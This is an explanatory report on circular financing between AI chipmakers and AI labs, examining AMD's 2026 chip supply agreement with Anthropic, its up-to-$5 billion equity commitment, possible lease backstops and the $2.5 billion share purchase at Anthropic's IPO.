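# AMD's investment in Anthropic and circular financing among AI chipmakers and their customers

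## How a supplier can fund its own customer

In circular financing, a supplier puts money into a customer, which can then spend it on the supplier's products. The practice became common in 2025 and 2026 among companies that make chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the AI labs that use them. In July 2026, for example, the American chipmaker AMD agreed to supply the AI lab Anthropic with chips and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. Such deals make many people uneasy. The economics blogger Noah Smith remarked in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025) that almost every article about a possible AI bust mentions them.

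### The companies

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) designs processors for data centers, personal computers and embedded devices. These include graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit training and running AI models because they do many calculations at once. AMD sells its newest GPUs, the MI450 series, in Helios, a rack-sized system that holds 72 of them. Meta and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were already large buyers, and Morningstar's *AMD*, an investment note on the July deal, counts Anthropic as the third leading AI customer.

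Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, and AMD is second. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Jensen Huang, who ran the company throughout the boom, resigned as chief executive the same month.

Anthropic makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profit against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly. It went public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of that year, and that about 80% of it came from businesses that pay by use. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, mostly in data centers it does not own.

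### Why labs order chips so early

Computing capacity has a long lead time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center. The AMD deal fits that pattern, since the companies signed in July 2026 and the first chips are due to be installed in the first half of 2027. A lab therefore has to decide how much capacity to order before it knows how many customers it will have.

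Anthropic began 2026 with revenue running at about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold annually. Amodei calculated that two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend and ordered $1 trillion a year of compute would go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion. He concluded that a lab must order less compute than the optimistic forecast calls for and accept that it may have to turn some business away.

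Ordering too little compute also hurts a lab, but the lab can survive it. It can take computers away from research or pay more for capacity at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of the company's updated prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this more expensive short-term compute in a single quarter.

Anthropic's customers make no comparable promise, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Four quarters at that rate would bring in $67.2 billion, slightly less than the payments due. Anthropic would need growth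 or savings to cover the difference, though it expects to grow and does have savings.

Chipmakers also order ahead. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers, for such things as memory and factory capacity, rose from $119 billion to $279 billion between the spring and late July of 2026, according to Hudson Labs. By November they had reached $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If buyers disappear, the chipmaker is left with the parts. This happened to Nvidia on a smaller scale in early 2025, when US export rules blocked sales of its H20 chip to China and it took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase obligations.

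A lab needs money or credit well before its sales revenue comes in, and a chipmaker that has already ordered the parts is eager for the lab to get that funding.

### Vendor financing, circular financing and round-tripping

Vendor financing is the oldest and broadest term for a supplier giving a customer money or credit that helps the customer buy the supplier's goods. Aircraft makers do it, and the telecom equipment maker Lucent did it on a large scale in the late 1990s. A Financial Times column, *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't*, argues that the AI deals are another example of the same practice.

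The term "circular financing" overlaps heavily with "vendor financing," but it emphasizes the route the money takes and also covers cases that a traditional vendor loan does not. A chipmaker may buy shares in a lab, which can then spend the cash on anything, including salaries. Or the lab may pay a cloud company for computing time, and the cloud company buys the chips.

In round-tripping, by contrast, firms inflate their reported revenue through sham trades, in which money goes out and comes back without a real purchase. Suppose one firm pays another $100 for advice it does not want, and the second pays the first $100 for software it will never install. Each reports $100 of sales, although no real sale took place. Critics sometimes use the word for the AI deals as well, which amounts to accusing the companies of fraud, whether or not the critics intend to.

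Delivery is the first test of whether a deal is ordinary or a sham. If the chips arrive and the customer uses them, a purchase took place, no matter who supplied the cash.

The price a chipmaker pays for a customer's shares also affects the real price of the chips. If it sells the customer $100 of chips and pays $20 for shares that any other investor would value at $12, the extra $8 is a discount on the chips. The sale is then worth $92, not the invoiced $100.

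An outsider can make that correction only if the companies disclose the terms. AMD announced its chip sale to Anthropic and its investment in the same press release, which is more than a company engaged in round-tripping would disclose, but it did not give a price for the chips.

If a customer's only cash comes from its supplier, its purchases show only that the supplier was willing to pay. Anthropic has much more than AMD's money. Mowshowitz counts about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, against an AMD investment of at most $5 billion. But a supplier's investment can also help attract money from others. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising startup that happens to be a customer, but adds that when Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet backed Anthropic, their confidence made other investors more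 willing to join in. On that view, suppliers' much smaller investments helped Anthropic raise some of the $131 billion.

Whether the supplier delivered the product is close to a yes-or-no question, and a "sale" without delivery is fraud. Customers vary in how much of their money comes from sources other than the supplier. If the supplier provided most of the cash, outsiders can learn rather little from the deal, even if it is legal and fully disclosed.

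### Four ways to put in $20

A small example shows how the main forms differ. A customer buys $100 of chips and pays in full on delivery. The supplier helps with $20 in one of four ways. In the bad case, the customer pays for the chips and then fails before repaying any loan or paying the guaranteed rent.

| What the supplier does | When its cash goes out | Its net cash if the customer thrives | Its net cash if the customer fails | What it holds after the failure |
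|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Lends $20 | At the start | $100 plus interest | $80 | A creditor's claim for $20 |
| (b) Buys $20 of the customer's shares | At the start | $80, plus shares that may have risen | $80 | Shares, probably worthless |
| (c) Gives the customer $20 of its own shares | Never | $100 | $100 | Nothing |
| (d) Guarantees $20 of the customer's rent | Only if the customer stops paying | $100 | $80 | A claim on the customer for the $20 it paid |

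The loan gives the supplier some protection because creditors are paid before shareholders. If the chips secure the loan, the supplier can take them back, but it would be selling used chips just after an AI company has failed, which is probably a bad time to sell. Loans of this general kind exist in the industry. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon, which sells compute to Anthropic, also holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to it.

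Buying shares is an equity investment, which carries no right to repayment. The supplier shares in the customer's gains but is paid last if the customer fails. AMD's deal with Anthropic is an equity investment. AMD's payments depend on milestones, which are events that a contract names as triggers for a payment or a share grant. If the milestone is the installation of chips, the supplier may pay after the sale instead of before it, as the table has it.

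Owning part of a customer also raises more concern than lending to it that the supplier could use its influence to make the customer buy more chips than it needs, say to rescue a weak quarter. Morningstar's analysts considered this possibility for Nvidia and OpenAI. They did not think it was happening or expect it to, since chipmakers tend to regret such tricks, but they thought a large shareholding would make it more plausible.

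A supplier that gives shares to a customer spends no cash, but its existing shareholders each end up owning a slightly smaller part of the company. The customer can sell the $20 of shares and put the money toward the chips, so in effect it gets a 20% discount. The usual instrument is a warrant, a right to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price, which may be close to zero. AMD gave OpenAI an option of this sort on up to roughly 10% of AMD, according to Reuters' *AMD Enters Major Deal with Anthropic* (2026). The size of the discount depends on the supplier's share price, so if the stock doubles before the customer sells, the $20 of help becomes $40. If the customer fails, the supplier has nothing to recover, although it keeps any shares the customer had not yet earned.

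This kind of guarantee, in which a third party promises to pay a customer's rent or debt if the customer does not, is called a backstop. It can help a company that leases its computers, as Anthropic does. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the owners of the buildings and machines borrow against the tenant's promise to pay. Lenders may doubt a young company's promise, but they will doubt it less if a rich chipmaker guarantees it.

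In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion in data center leases, Hudson Labs found. AMD was in talks about a backstop for Anthropic's leases, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Nvidia has also promised to take any unused computing capacity at CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia's chips. Morningstar's analysts observe that this gives Nvidia a reason not to overload CoreWeave with chips. A backstop requires no cash from the supplier at signing, but payment comes due when a customer is in trouble, quite possibly at the same time as other customers.

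### Gigawatts and "up to"

Companies announce these orders in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough to power about 750,000 American homes, according to Reuters. A one-gigawatt order is for enough chips and supporting equipment to draw that much power. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and supplies 300 megawatts, or about 730,000 processors per gigawatt. Newer chips draw more power each, so a gigawatt of MI450s would contain fewer.

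Cost estimates are just as imprecise. AMD executives speak of double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt. Huang estimated as much as $50 billion, and UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* uses the same ratio, equating 10 gigawatts with about $500 billion of investment. Amodei gave Patel a figure of $10–15 billion a year, or $50–75 billion over five years. These higher figures are for working capacity, so the chipmaker receives only part of the money.

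In its release, AMD promises up to 2 gigawatts of chips and an investment of up to $5 billion. Only the first gigawatt has a starting date. The release ends with a list of risks, including the loss of a significant customer and uncertainties over orders and shipments. Most of that list is boilerplate, but it is accurate, because "up to" sets a maximum without guaranteeing a minimum.

A minimum commitment sets a floor on what a customer must pay a supplier, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion through May 2033 on such terms, Zinner reports. Its agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, but that figure is less firm because either side can end them on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

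Headline totals tend to mix the two. On the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Fortune ran two articles with different totals. Kahn reported at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported $542–567 billion. Zinner declines to add up the figures because some are minimum payments, some can be cancelled and others depend on what suppliers eventually deliver.

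### What is at stake

Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in one morning in July 2026 after reports that it might backstop a data center for OpenAI (Axios, *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, 2026). Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley has warned that circular financing can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value, Quartz reported.

That warning contains two complaints. The first is about the supplier's accounts. A $100 sale that needed $20 of the supplier's help may be worth $100, $80 or something in between, depending on what happens to the $20. The second is about what outsiders can learn from the announcement. They read an order as a demand signal, or evidence of how much customers want a product and can pay for it, and a supplier that helps with the payment may make that signal less reliable. The question for the AMD deal and each of the others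 is when a supplier's money changes what a sale is worth or what it shows about demand.

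## The July 2026 agreement between AMD and Anthropic

AMD and Anthropic announced their agreement on July 22, 2026. Besides the chip order and the investment, it includes a joint software project and a promise by AMD to use Claude in its engineering work. Money and work therefore go both ways between the companies. The only dollar figure they published was the $5 billion ceiling on the investment.

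### The announced terms

The order is for up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X chips, part of the MI450 series, starting in the first half of 2027. AMD also supplies the central processors and networking chips in the Helios racks. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* reports that each rack has 31 terabytes of fast memory. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports that this is 50% more than Nvidia's flagship Vera Rubin systems have. A large model has to fit in memory to run quickly, so a lab might want these machines whether or not AMD invested in it.

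Other customers are ahead of Anthropic in the queue. OpenAI and Meta each expected their first gigawatt to start in the second half of 2026, and Oracle planned to begin installing 50,000 MI450 chips that summer. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the first Helios racks would ship late in the third quarter (AllMind, *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). Deliveries to OpenAI and Meta were getting under way by early November (Colliander, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, 2026). If AMD has trouble producing those orders, Anthropic's may be delayed too.

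The July release officially confirmed for the first time that Anthropic was already using AMD's previous-generation chip, the MI355X. A few days earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had spotted a file in an AMD director's public code repository that listed Anthropic as a customer with the highest priority setting, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody has published how many MI355X chips Anthropic uses, but its use of them before AMD announced any investment is modest evidence that it wanted the product.

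The software project concerns ROCm, the AMD platform that translates a customer's AI model into a form AMD's chips can run. The companies will use Claude to speed up ROCm's development and to make programs run faster on AMD's GPUs. The work could make Anthropic's models cheaper to run and give AMD a better ROCm to offer all its customers.

AMD also promised to "broadly adopt" Claude across its engineering and product development teams, which makes AMD a customer of Anthropic as well as a supplier and shareholder. The companies did not say what AMD will pay. AMD spent $2.5 billion on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, or about $10 billion a year at that rate. If it spent 5% as much on Claude (an invented figure), Anthropic would receive about $500 million a year, far less than the likely cost of the chips.

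Companies that trade several things with each other can offset a change in one price with a change in another. AMD could slightly overpay for Claude and overcharge Anthropic for its racks by the same amount, which would leave neither company better or worse off but increase the sales both report. There is no evidence that they have done this, but outsiders could not check because the prices are unpublished.

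AMD "has committed" to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's equity "in the future," according to the release, which covers the investment in one sentence. The companies gave no date, share price or conditions.

### What reporters and AMD's quarterly filing added

Reuters reported that the order is worth tens of billions of dollars and that AMD's investment depends on deployment milestones. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the US securities regulator in August, is consistent with this. It discloses new investment commitments of up to $5.0 billion, "subject to certain contingencies," which AMD expects to make through fiscal 2028. AMD did not name Anthropic there, but the amount and timing match.

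If AMD pays only once the chips are installed, Anthropic or its landlord has to pay for them first. The investment then works less like an advance and more like a reward for going through with the order, although AMD gets shares in return. The first payment doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because AMD has already bought $2.5 billion of the stock and the first gigawatt is not due until 2027.

According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal, which broke the news, also reported that Anthropic would put some of the AMD chips in its own data centers and lease further capacity from cloud companies, including newer ones that specialize in AI. Anthropic may therefore buy only part of the 2 gigawatts of chips that several headlines said it was buying. AMD's release is consistent with this, because it uses the verb "deploy" throughout, which covers chips that Anthropic owns or rents.

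### How a backstop would work, and whether AMD signed one

The backstop that AMD was discussing in July, according to the Journal, could bind it for many years because data center leases are long. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf. Two gigawatts is about five times that capacity.

With a guarantee, the landlord could collect from AMD if the tenant didn't pay. AMD had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and earned $2.3 billion that quarter. The guarantee would benefit AMD because customers won't take delivery of its Helios racks until they have a powered building to put them in.

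AMD already guarantees leases for other companies. On June 27, 2026, its maximum exposure was $4.1 billion, on data center leases of up to 15 years for partners it did not name. AMD says the exposure shrinks as the tenant pays rent. For example, if AMD guaranteed a 15-year lease at $200 million a year, its maximum loss would start at $3 billion and fall to $2 billion after five years. If the tenant then defaulted, AMD might owe less than that maximum if the landlord found another tenant.

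AMD records each guarantee at its estimated fair value, which depends on how likely the partner is to default. It considered the effect of the full $4.1 billion in guarantees immaterial to its financial statements. That is reasonable while its partners are financially sound, but the estimate would rise quickly if they ran into financial trouble. AMD sometimes receives warrants in exchange for a guarantee, presumably on the partner's shares, which may compensate it for the risk.

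The $4.1 billion cannot include a backstop that was still under discussion in late July. AMD's August filing also describes major commitments it made after June 27, including the $5.0 billion of investments and $9.5 billion of new data center leases, but mentions no new guarantee. AMD therefore probably had not signed a large backstop for Anthropic by early August. It is unclear whether AMD has signed one since, and estimates of what it has at stake in Anthropic should not include a figure for a backstop.

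AMD is also the tenant on $9.5 billion of leases that begin in 2027 and 2028 and run for up to 16 years. A chipmaker that rents a building and passes it on to a customer takes much the same risk as a guarantor, except that it owes the rent from the first day. The lease dates overlap with Anthropic's installation, but also with OpenAI's and Meta's, and AMD may want the space for its own engineers.

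A backstop from AMD would not be unusual for Anthropic. Forkast describes one arrangement in which a separate company buys Google's AI chips with debt that relies on the credit of the chipmaker Broadcom, rather than Anthropic's, and leases the chips to Anthropic. In another, J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if its client does not.

### How much of the order AMD is funding

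The price of the chips has not been published, so it has to be estimated from another deal. The closest is AMD's February 2026 agreement with Meta, which also starts with MI450 chips. Meta may buy up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years for 6 gigawatts, according to Khaleej Times' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026), and Colliander gave the same total in November. At that price of $10 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 2 gigawatts would cost $20 billion, and $5 billion is 25% of that.

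AMD's agreement with OpenAI suggests a higher price. It also covers 6 gigawatts, and AMD's management expected it to bring in well over $100 billion in the next few years, according to VectorShift's summary of AMD's third-quarter 2025 results. Even at $100 billion, a gigawatt would cost about $16.7 billion.

| Basis for the estimate | Per gigawatt | For 2 gigawatts | $5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
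| Meta's order, at $60 billion for 6 gigawatts | $10 billion | $20 billion | 25% |
| OpenAI's order, at $100 billion for 6 gigawatts | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion | 15% |
| Huang's upper estimate for working capacity | $50 billion | $100 billion | 5% |

The first two rows compare AMD's investment with its sales, which is the relevant comparison for judging its revenue. The last row compares the investment with the full cost of getting the computers running, including the building and the power supply. AMD is contributing a small part of that cost.

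It is unclear why two orders of the same size differ by $40 billion or more. The totals may cover different things. The $60 billion is for AI chips and may or may not include the central processors Meta is also buying, while AMD's expectation for OpenAI is for revenue and could include everything in the rack. The periods may also differ, since one total covers five years and the other "the next few years." Later gigawatts will use newer chips, whose prices are hard to predict. Any of these factors could also lead two reporters to give different totals for the same deal.

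A better figure for Anthropic would require either the contract or the price and power draw of a Helios rack. Without those, the most useful evidence is AMD's executives' statement that a gigawatt can cost double-digit billions of dollars. Taken literally, that means at least $10 billion, so 25% is close to the highest plausible share if both companies reach their ceilings. The share could be higher if Anthropic got a lower invoice price. It may have asked for one because, unlike Meta, it doesn't receive AMD shares as it buys, which lower what Meta really pays.

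The share could also rise if Anthropic stops after installing the first gigawatt, for $10–16.7 billion. It would still be 15–25% if AMD had invested only the first $2.5 billion by then, but 30–50% if AMD had already invested the full $5 billion because the milestones had been met.

The investment looks larger when compared with profit instead of sales. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD kept 54 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of making its products. At that margin, a $20 billion order would leave $10.8 billion, and the $5 billion investment is 46% of that. The margin on AI racks may differ from the company average, and AMD would still have other expenses to pay. But AMD gets shares for its $5 billion, so the money is an investment that could lose value rather than an expense.

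### Following one dollar

It is hard to trace actual money through the simple version of circular financing, in which AMD pays Anthropic for shares and Anthropic uses the same money to buy AMD's chips.

It is unclear whether bondholders are funding AMD's investment in Anthropic. In August 2026, weeks after the pledge, AMD raised $4.75 billion in its largest dollar bond sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*). That is close to the $5 billion pledged, but AMD had also generated $5.3 billion from its operations in the first half of the year, and it had $875 million of older notes falling due in 2026. Because money is interchangeable, the bonds could equally have paid for memory chips or the old debt.

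AMD's investment adds to the roughly $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which took the figure from SpaceX's prospectus. AMD's entire $5 billion would cover four months of that. Insider Monkey's *Anthropic Bet Tens of Billions on AMD* cites a Reuters report that, about a month after the AMD announcement, Anthropic also agreed to spend $45 billion over six years, or $625 million a month, to rent Nvidia-powered capacity. AMD's money could easily help pay for chips made by Nvidia, its main competitor.

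South (2026), in *Anthropic Has Locked In Over $600 Billion of Computing*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at more than $600 billion, and EconoTimes put them at $900.9 billion through 2045. If Anthropic spread each dollar of AMD's investment over all those commitments in proportion to their size, roughly 2 to 6 cents would go toward the AMD order. This is consistent with the 15–25% above, because AMD's investment may equal a quarter of its sale to Anthropic even though Anthropic spends nearly all of its money elsewhere.

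Renting chips through a cloud company would add another step between Anthropic's payments and AMD's revenue. AMD (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle, Vultr and Tensorwave among the companies deploying Helios, and Su said that Microsoft will use the racks partly to serve its AI customers. None of them has been confirmed as a host for Anthropic's AMD chips. If one of them is a host, it buys the racks and is AMD's customer on paper, while Anthropic pays it rent over several years. The cloud company may well borrow to buy the racks, in which case the lender's money goes to AMD and Anthropic's rent later helps repay the loan.

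AMD reports multi-year contracts to buy cloud computing capacity, which it expects to use itself or assign to others. The cloud providers may sell the capacity to other customers, in which case AMD owes less. This reduces the providers' risk, because AMD pays for whatever other customers don't take. AMD does not say whether these providers also buy its chips or whether Anthropic is involved in the contracts. If the providers do buy its chips, some of AMD's money returns to it through chip sales without passing through an AI lab.

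Asking what would have happened without AMD's investment is more informative than tracing the cash. By October, Anthropic had enough money to pay for a $20 billion order several times over, so it probably did not need AMD's $5 billion to make the purchase. The investment may have helped AMD win business that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, Google or Amazon, all of which already supplied Anthropic with chips.

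### How firm the order is

AMD and Anthropic have not disclosed the price, the quantity Anthropic must take, the milestone schedule or the cost of cancelling. Those terms would answer most of these questions.

AMD's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Meta probably set out how much each customer plans to buy, with the binding commitments made later in purchase orders. Companies have to report how much revenue they still expect from signed contracts that were meant to last more than a year. AMD's total on June 27, 2026 was $222 million. By then it had announced up to 12 gigawatts of orders from OpenAI and Meta, worth $120 billion or more at the Meta price, so those agreements can hardly be in the total. Purchase orders that run for a year or less would not count toward it. AMD's wording also supports this explanation, since it reports that each customer "intends to deploy" up to 6 gigawatts.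 The Anthropic agreement came too late for the June figure, but it may well work the same way, since its quantity is also stated as "up to" a maximum.

The milestone schedule determines how much of AMD's money is at risk before Anthropic has taken many chips. Equal payments for equal deliveries would keep AMD's investment proportional to Anthropic's purchases, while early milestones would leave AMD holding a lot of stock in a customer that had bought little. "Deployment" could mean, for example, delivery to a building, installation, or running Claude on the chips. AMD could collect payment for a rack months before Claude runs on it.

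The cancellation terms matter because Anthropic has negotiated easy cancellation in other contracts. For example, it can end its SpaceX contract, which otherwise runs to May 2029, with ninety days' notice. If the AMD agreement has a similar clause, Anthropic's commitment to the second gigawatt is closer to an option than a firm order.

AMD has less freedom with its own suppliers. At the end of June, it had $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments, mainly for silicon wafers, other components and cloud capacity. Of that total, $17.4 billion was due before the end of 2026. AMD cannot cancel those contracts without significant penalties, regardless of what its customers do.

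## How AMD paid the first $2.5 billion

AMD made its first payment on November 20, 2026, the day Anthropic closed its initial public offering. It bought the shares from Anthropic at the public offering price in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. The July milestones would not have required a payment until 2027, when the first chips are due.

### The purchase at the offering

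Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In the private placement, Anthropic sold another 313 million shares to AMD and six other companies for $26.0 billion. AMD paid $2.5 billion, about 2% of the combined total. Anthropic did not depend on AMD's money, since the public offering would have gone ahead even if the placement had failed.

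AMD agreed to spend a fixed sum, so the number of shares it got depended on the price. Anthropic had expected to sell shares at $70–78 each. At the midpoint of $74, AMD would have received about 33.8 million shares, but at $83 it received 30,120,481, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is about 0.23% of the company, or about 0.17% counting all the shares Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees and Amazon.

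AMD paid the same price for Anthropic's shares as public investors did, so it is easy to check whether AMD overpaid to give Anthropic a hidden discount on the chips. The shares AMD bought have no general vote and are harder to sell for now, so they may be worth slightly less than the public's. If they were worth 3% less (an invented figure), AMD would have overpaid by $75 million, or about 0.4% of a $20 billion chip order.

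### What the dollar-for-dollar credit changes

The purchase counts toward the July commitment "on a dollar-for-dollar basis," according to Anthropic's final prospectus (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). AMD's maximum investment is therefore still $5 billion, not $7.5 billion.

AMD has paid the first $2.5 billion in advance, so it owes nothing more until the July milestones have released more than $2.5 billion in total, and then it owes only the difference. For example, if the milestones have released $3 billion, AMD owes $500 million.

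The milestone schedule is unknown, so the table below is based on the simplest assumption, that the money becomes due in proportion to the chips installed, at $2.5 billion per gigawatt.

| Chips Anthropic has installed | AMD's total investment on the July terms | AMD's total investment after the November purchase |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2.5 billion |
| 0.5 gigawatts | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
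| 1 gigawatt | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1.5 gigawatts | $3.75 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 2 gigawatts | $5 billion | $5 billion |

On this schedule, if Anthropic installs at least a gigawatt, the November purchase changes only the timing of AMD's investment. If Anthropic installs less, AMD will have invested more than the July terms required. In the worst case, Anthropic would take none of the chips, and AMD would be left with $2.5 billion of Anthropic stock, which it could sell.

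A different schedule would change when AMD has to pay again. If the $2.5 billion covered only the first half-gigawatt, AMD would owe more as soon as Anthropic exceeded that amount. If most of the money were tied to the last deliveries, AMD might pay nothing more until well into the second gigawatt.

Half of the maximum investment no longer depends on deployment. AMD made the November payment before Anthropic had gone through with the order, which brings the payment closer to textbook circular financing.

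Anthropic also gets no new money from AMD for installing the first chips. That could weaken its reason to install them, but probably not by much. A promise to buy shares at the market price is worth little to a company that has just sold $91.6 billion of them to the public. It would be worth more if Anthropic's stock fell so far that no one else would buy it, or if the agreement let Anthropic sell to AMD above the market price. Anthropic has stronger reasons to install the chips, since it needs the computing capacity and its customers pay for it.

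The early payment gives Anthropic some certainty because, as Zinner points out, the company no longer has to wait for this part of the money or meet conditions to get it.

### What AMD got for its money

AMD holds Class N shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares have the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except for voting and conversion. Class N holders can vote only where the law requires that they be allowed to.

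Ordinary shares would not have given AMD much influence either. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a special share, and all Class A shareholders share the other 49.9%. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors. With 0.23% of the company, AMD would have had well under 1% of the general vote, far too little to push Anthropic into buying more chips than it needs.

AMD may have more leverage through its contracts than through its shares. Zinner notes that suppliers' agreements with Anthropic give them additional rights, such as control over when some of the financing becomes available. He does not treat this as evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

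AMD cannot yet sell its Anthropic shares freely because Anthropic did not register them with the US securities regulator. US rules generally require holders of such "restricted securities" to wait at least six months before selling them on the open market, unless the company registers them sooner. For AMD, that means waiting until about May 20, 2027, around the time the first chips are due.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that AMD did not agree to a lock-up on top of that. A lock-up is a promise not to sell shares for a set period after an offering. Underwriters commonly ask a company's existing shareholders for one so that a wave of selling does not push the price down.

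AMD's non-voting shares will generally convert into ordinary Class A shares, which carry a vote, when AMD sells them to an unrelated buyer. Their lack of a vote should therefore not lower the sale price much.

Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 the week after the offering, below what AMD paid, but closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They closed at $121.04 on December 3, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). On December 4 they rose another 4.1%, to about $126, according to *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), by the Chinese financial commentary account 商业侦探社. AMD's shares fell that day, as did those of most chipmakers.

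| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price | Value of AMD's stake | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 (purchase) | $83.00 | $2.50 billion | – |
| Week of November 23 (low) | $73.85 | $2.22 billion | –$0.28 billion |
| November 30 | $106.45 | $3.21 billion | +$0.71 billion |
| December 3 | $121.04 | $3.65 billion | +$1.15 billion |
| December 4 | about $126 | $3.80 billion | +$1.30 billion |

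At the latest price, AMD has gained about 52% on its shares in two weeks, so paying early has turned out well so far. At the December 3 price, $2.5 billion would have bought 20.7 million shares, about a third fewer than AMD got.

Some of the rise may come from investors buying ahead of index funds rather than from Anthropic's business. Nasdaq will add the company to its Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, and funds that track the index, which manage more than $800 billion, will have to buy its shares. AMD cannot count on the price staying this high until May.

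### How AMD could afford it

AMD could have paid the $2.5 billion without borrowing. It had $13.1 billion of cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it would have had more than $10 billion left. Its debt at the time was $3.2 billion.

AMD also reported free cash flow of $4.1 billion for the first half of 2026, which is the cash its operations generated minus its spending on property and equipment. Free cash flow fell from $2.6 billion in the first quarter to $1.6 billion in the second, partly because AMD doubled its spending on property and equipment to $808 million. In the third quarter AMD earned a net profit of $2.43 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit* (2026). Profit can include sales that customers haven't paid for yet, but this figure suggests that AMD was not in financial difficulty when it bought the shares.

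The $4.75 billion of bonds that AMD sold in August mature in three to ten years, and investors were keen to buy them. The ten-year bonds pay 0.9 percentage points more than US government debt, about a quarter of a point less than the banks first suggested.

AMD said the bonds were for general corporate purposes, possibly including repaying debt, and has not linked them to Anthropic. Stanciuc is skeptical because the amount is so close to the July pledge, and she asks why a chipmaker with so much cash wants more. Whatever AMD's reason for borrowing, she thinks it fits a pattern of suppliers funding their own customers.

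Her question has a fairly ordinary answer. AMD had to meet $17.4 billion of commitments by the end of the year, mainly to its suppliers, and that was more than all the cash it had. Sales would cover much of that, but a chipmaker has to pay for wafers and memory before its customers pay for the finished chips. AMD's second-quarter revenue was 50% higher than a year earlier, and a company growing that fast needs more cash to cover the delay.

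The timing fits the critics' reading only loosely. AMD paid half of the $5 billion in November, three months after the bond sale, and the rest could fall due as late as 2028. If AMD had wanted to borrow only for Anthropic, it could have waited. But its finance staff knew about the $5 billion when they decided how much to borrow, so the investment was probably one of several reasons for the bond sale.

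AMD's cash position also makes it less important whether the $2.5 billion came from the bonds. AMD's June cash plus the bond money, minus the $875 million of older notes due in September and the $2.5 billion, comes to about $14.5 billion, not counting anything the business has earned or spent since. Even if every borrowed dollar went to Anthropic, AMD would owe the bondholders the same amount whatever happened to Anthropic's stock, so AMD's shareholders bear the risk in the shares.

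### How the stake affects AMD's reported profit

Buying the shares did not change AMD's profit, because AMD exchanged cash for shares worth about the same amount. AMD's profit rises or falls with Anthropic's share price.

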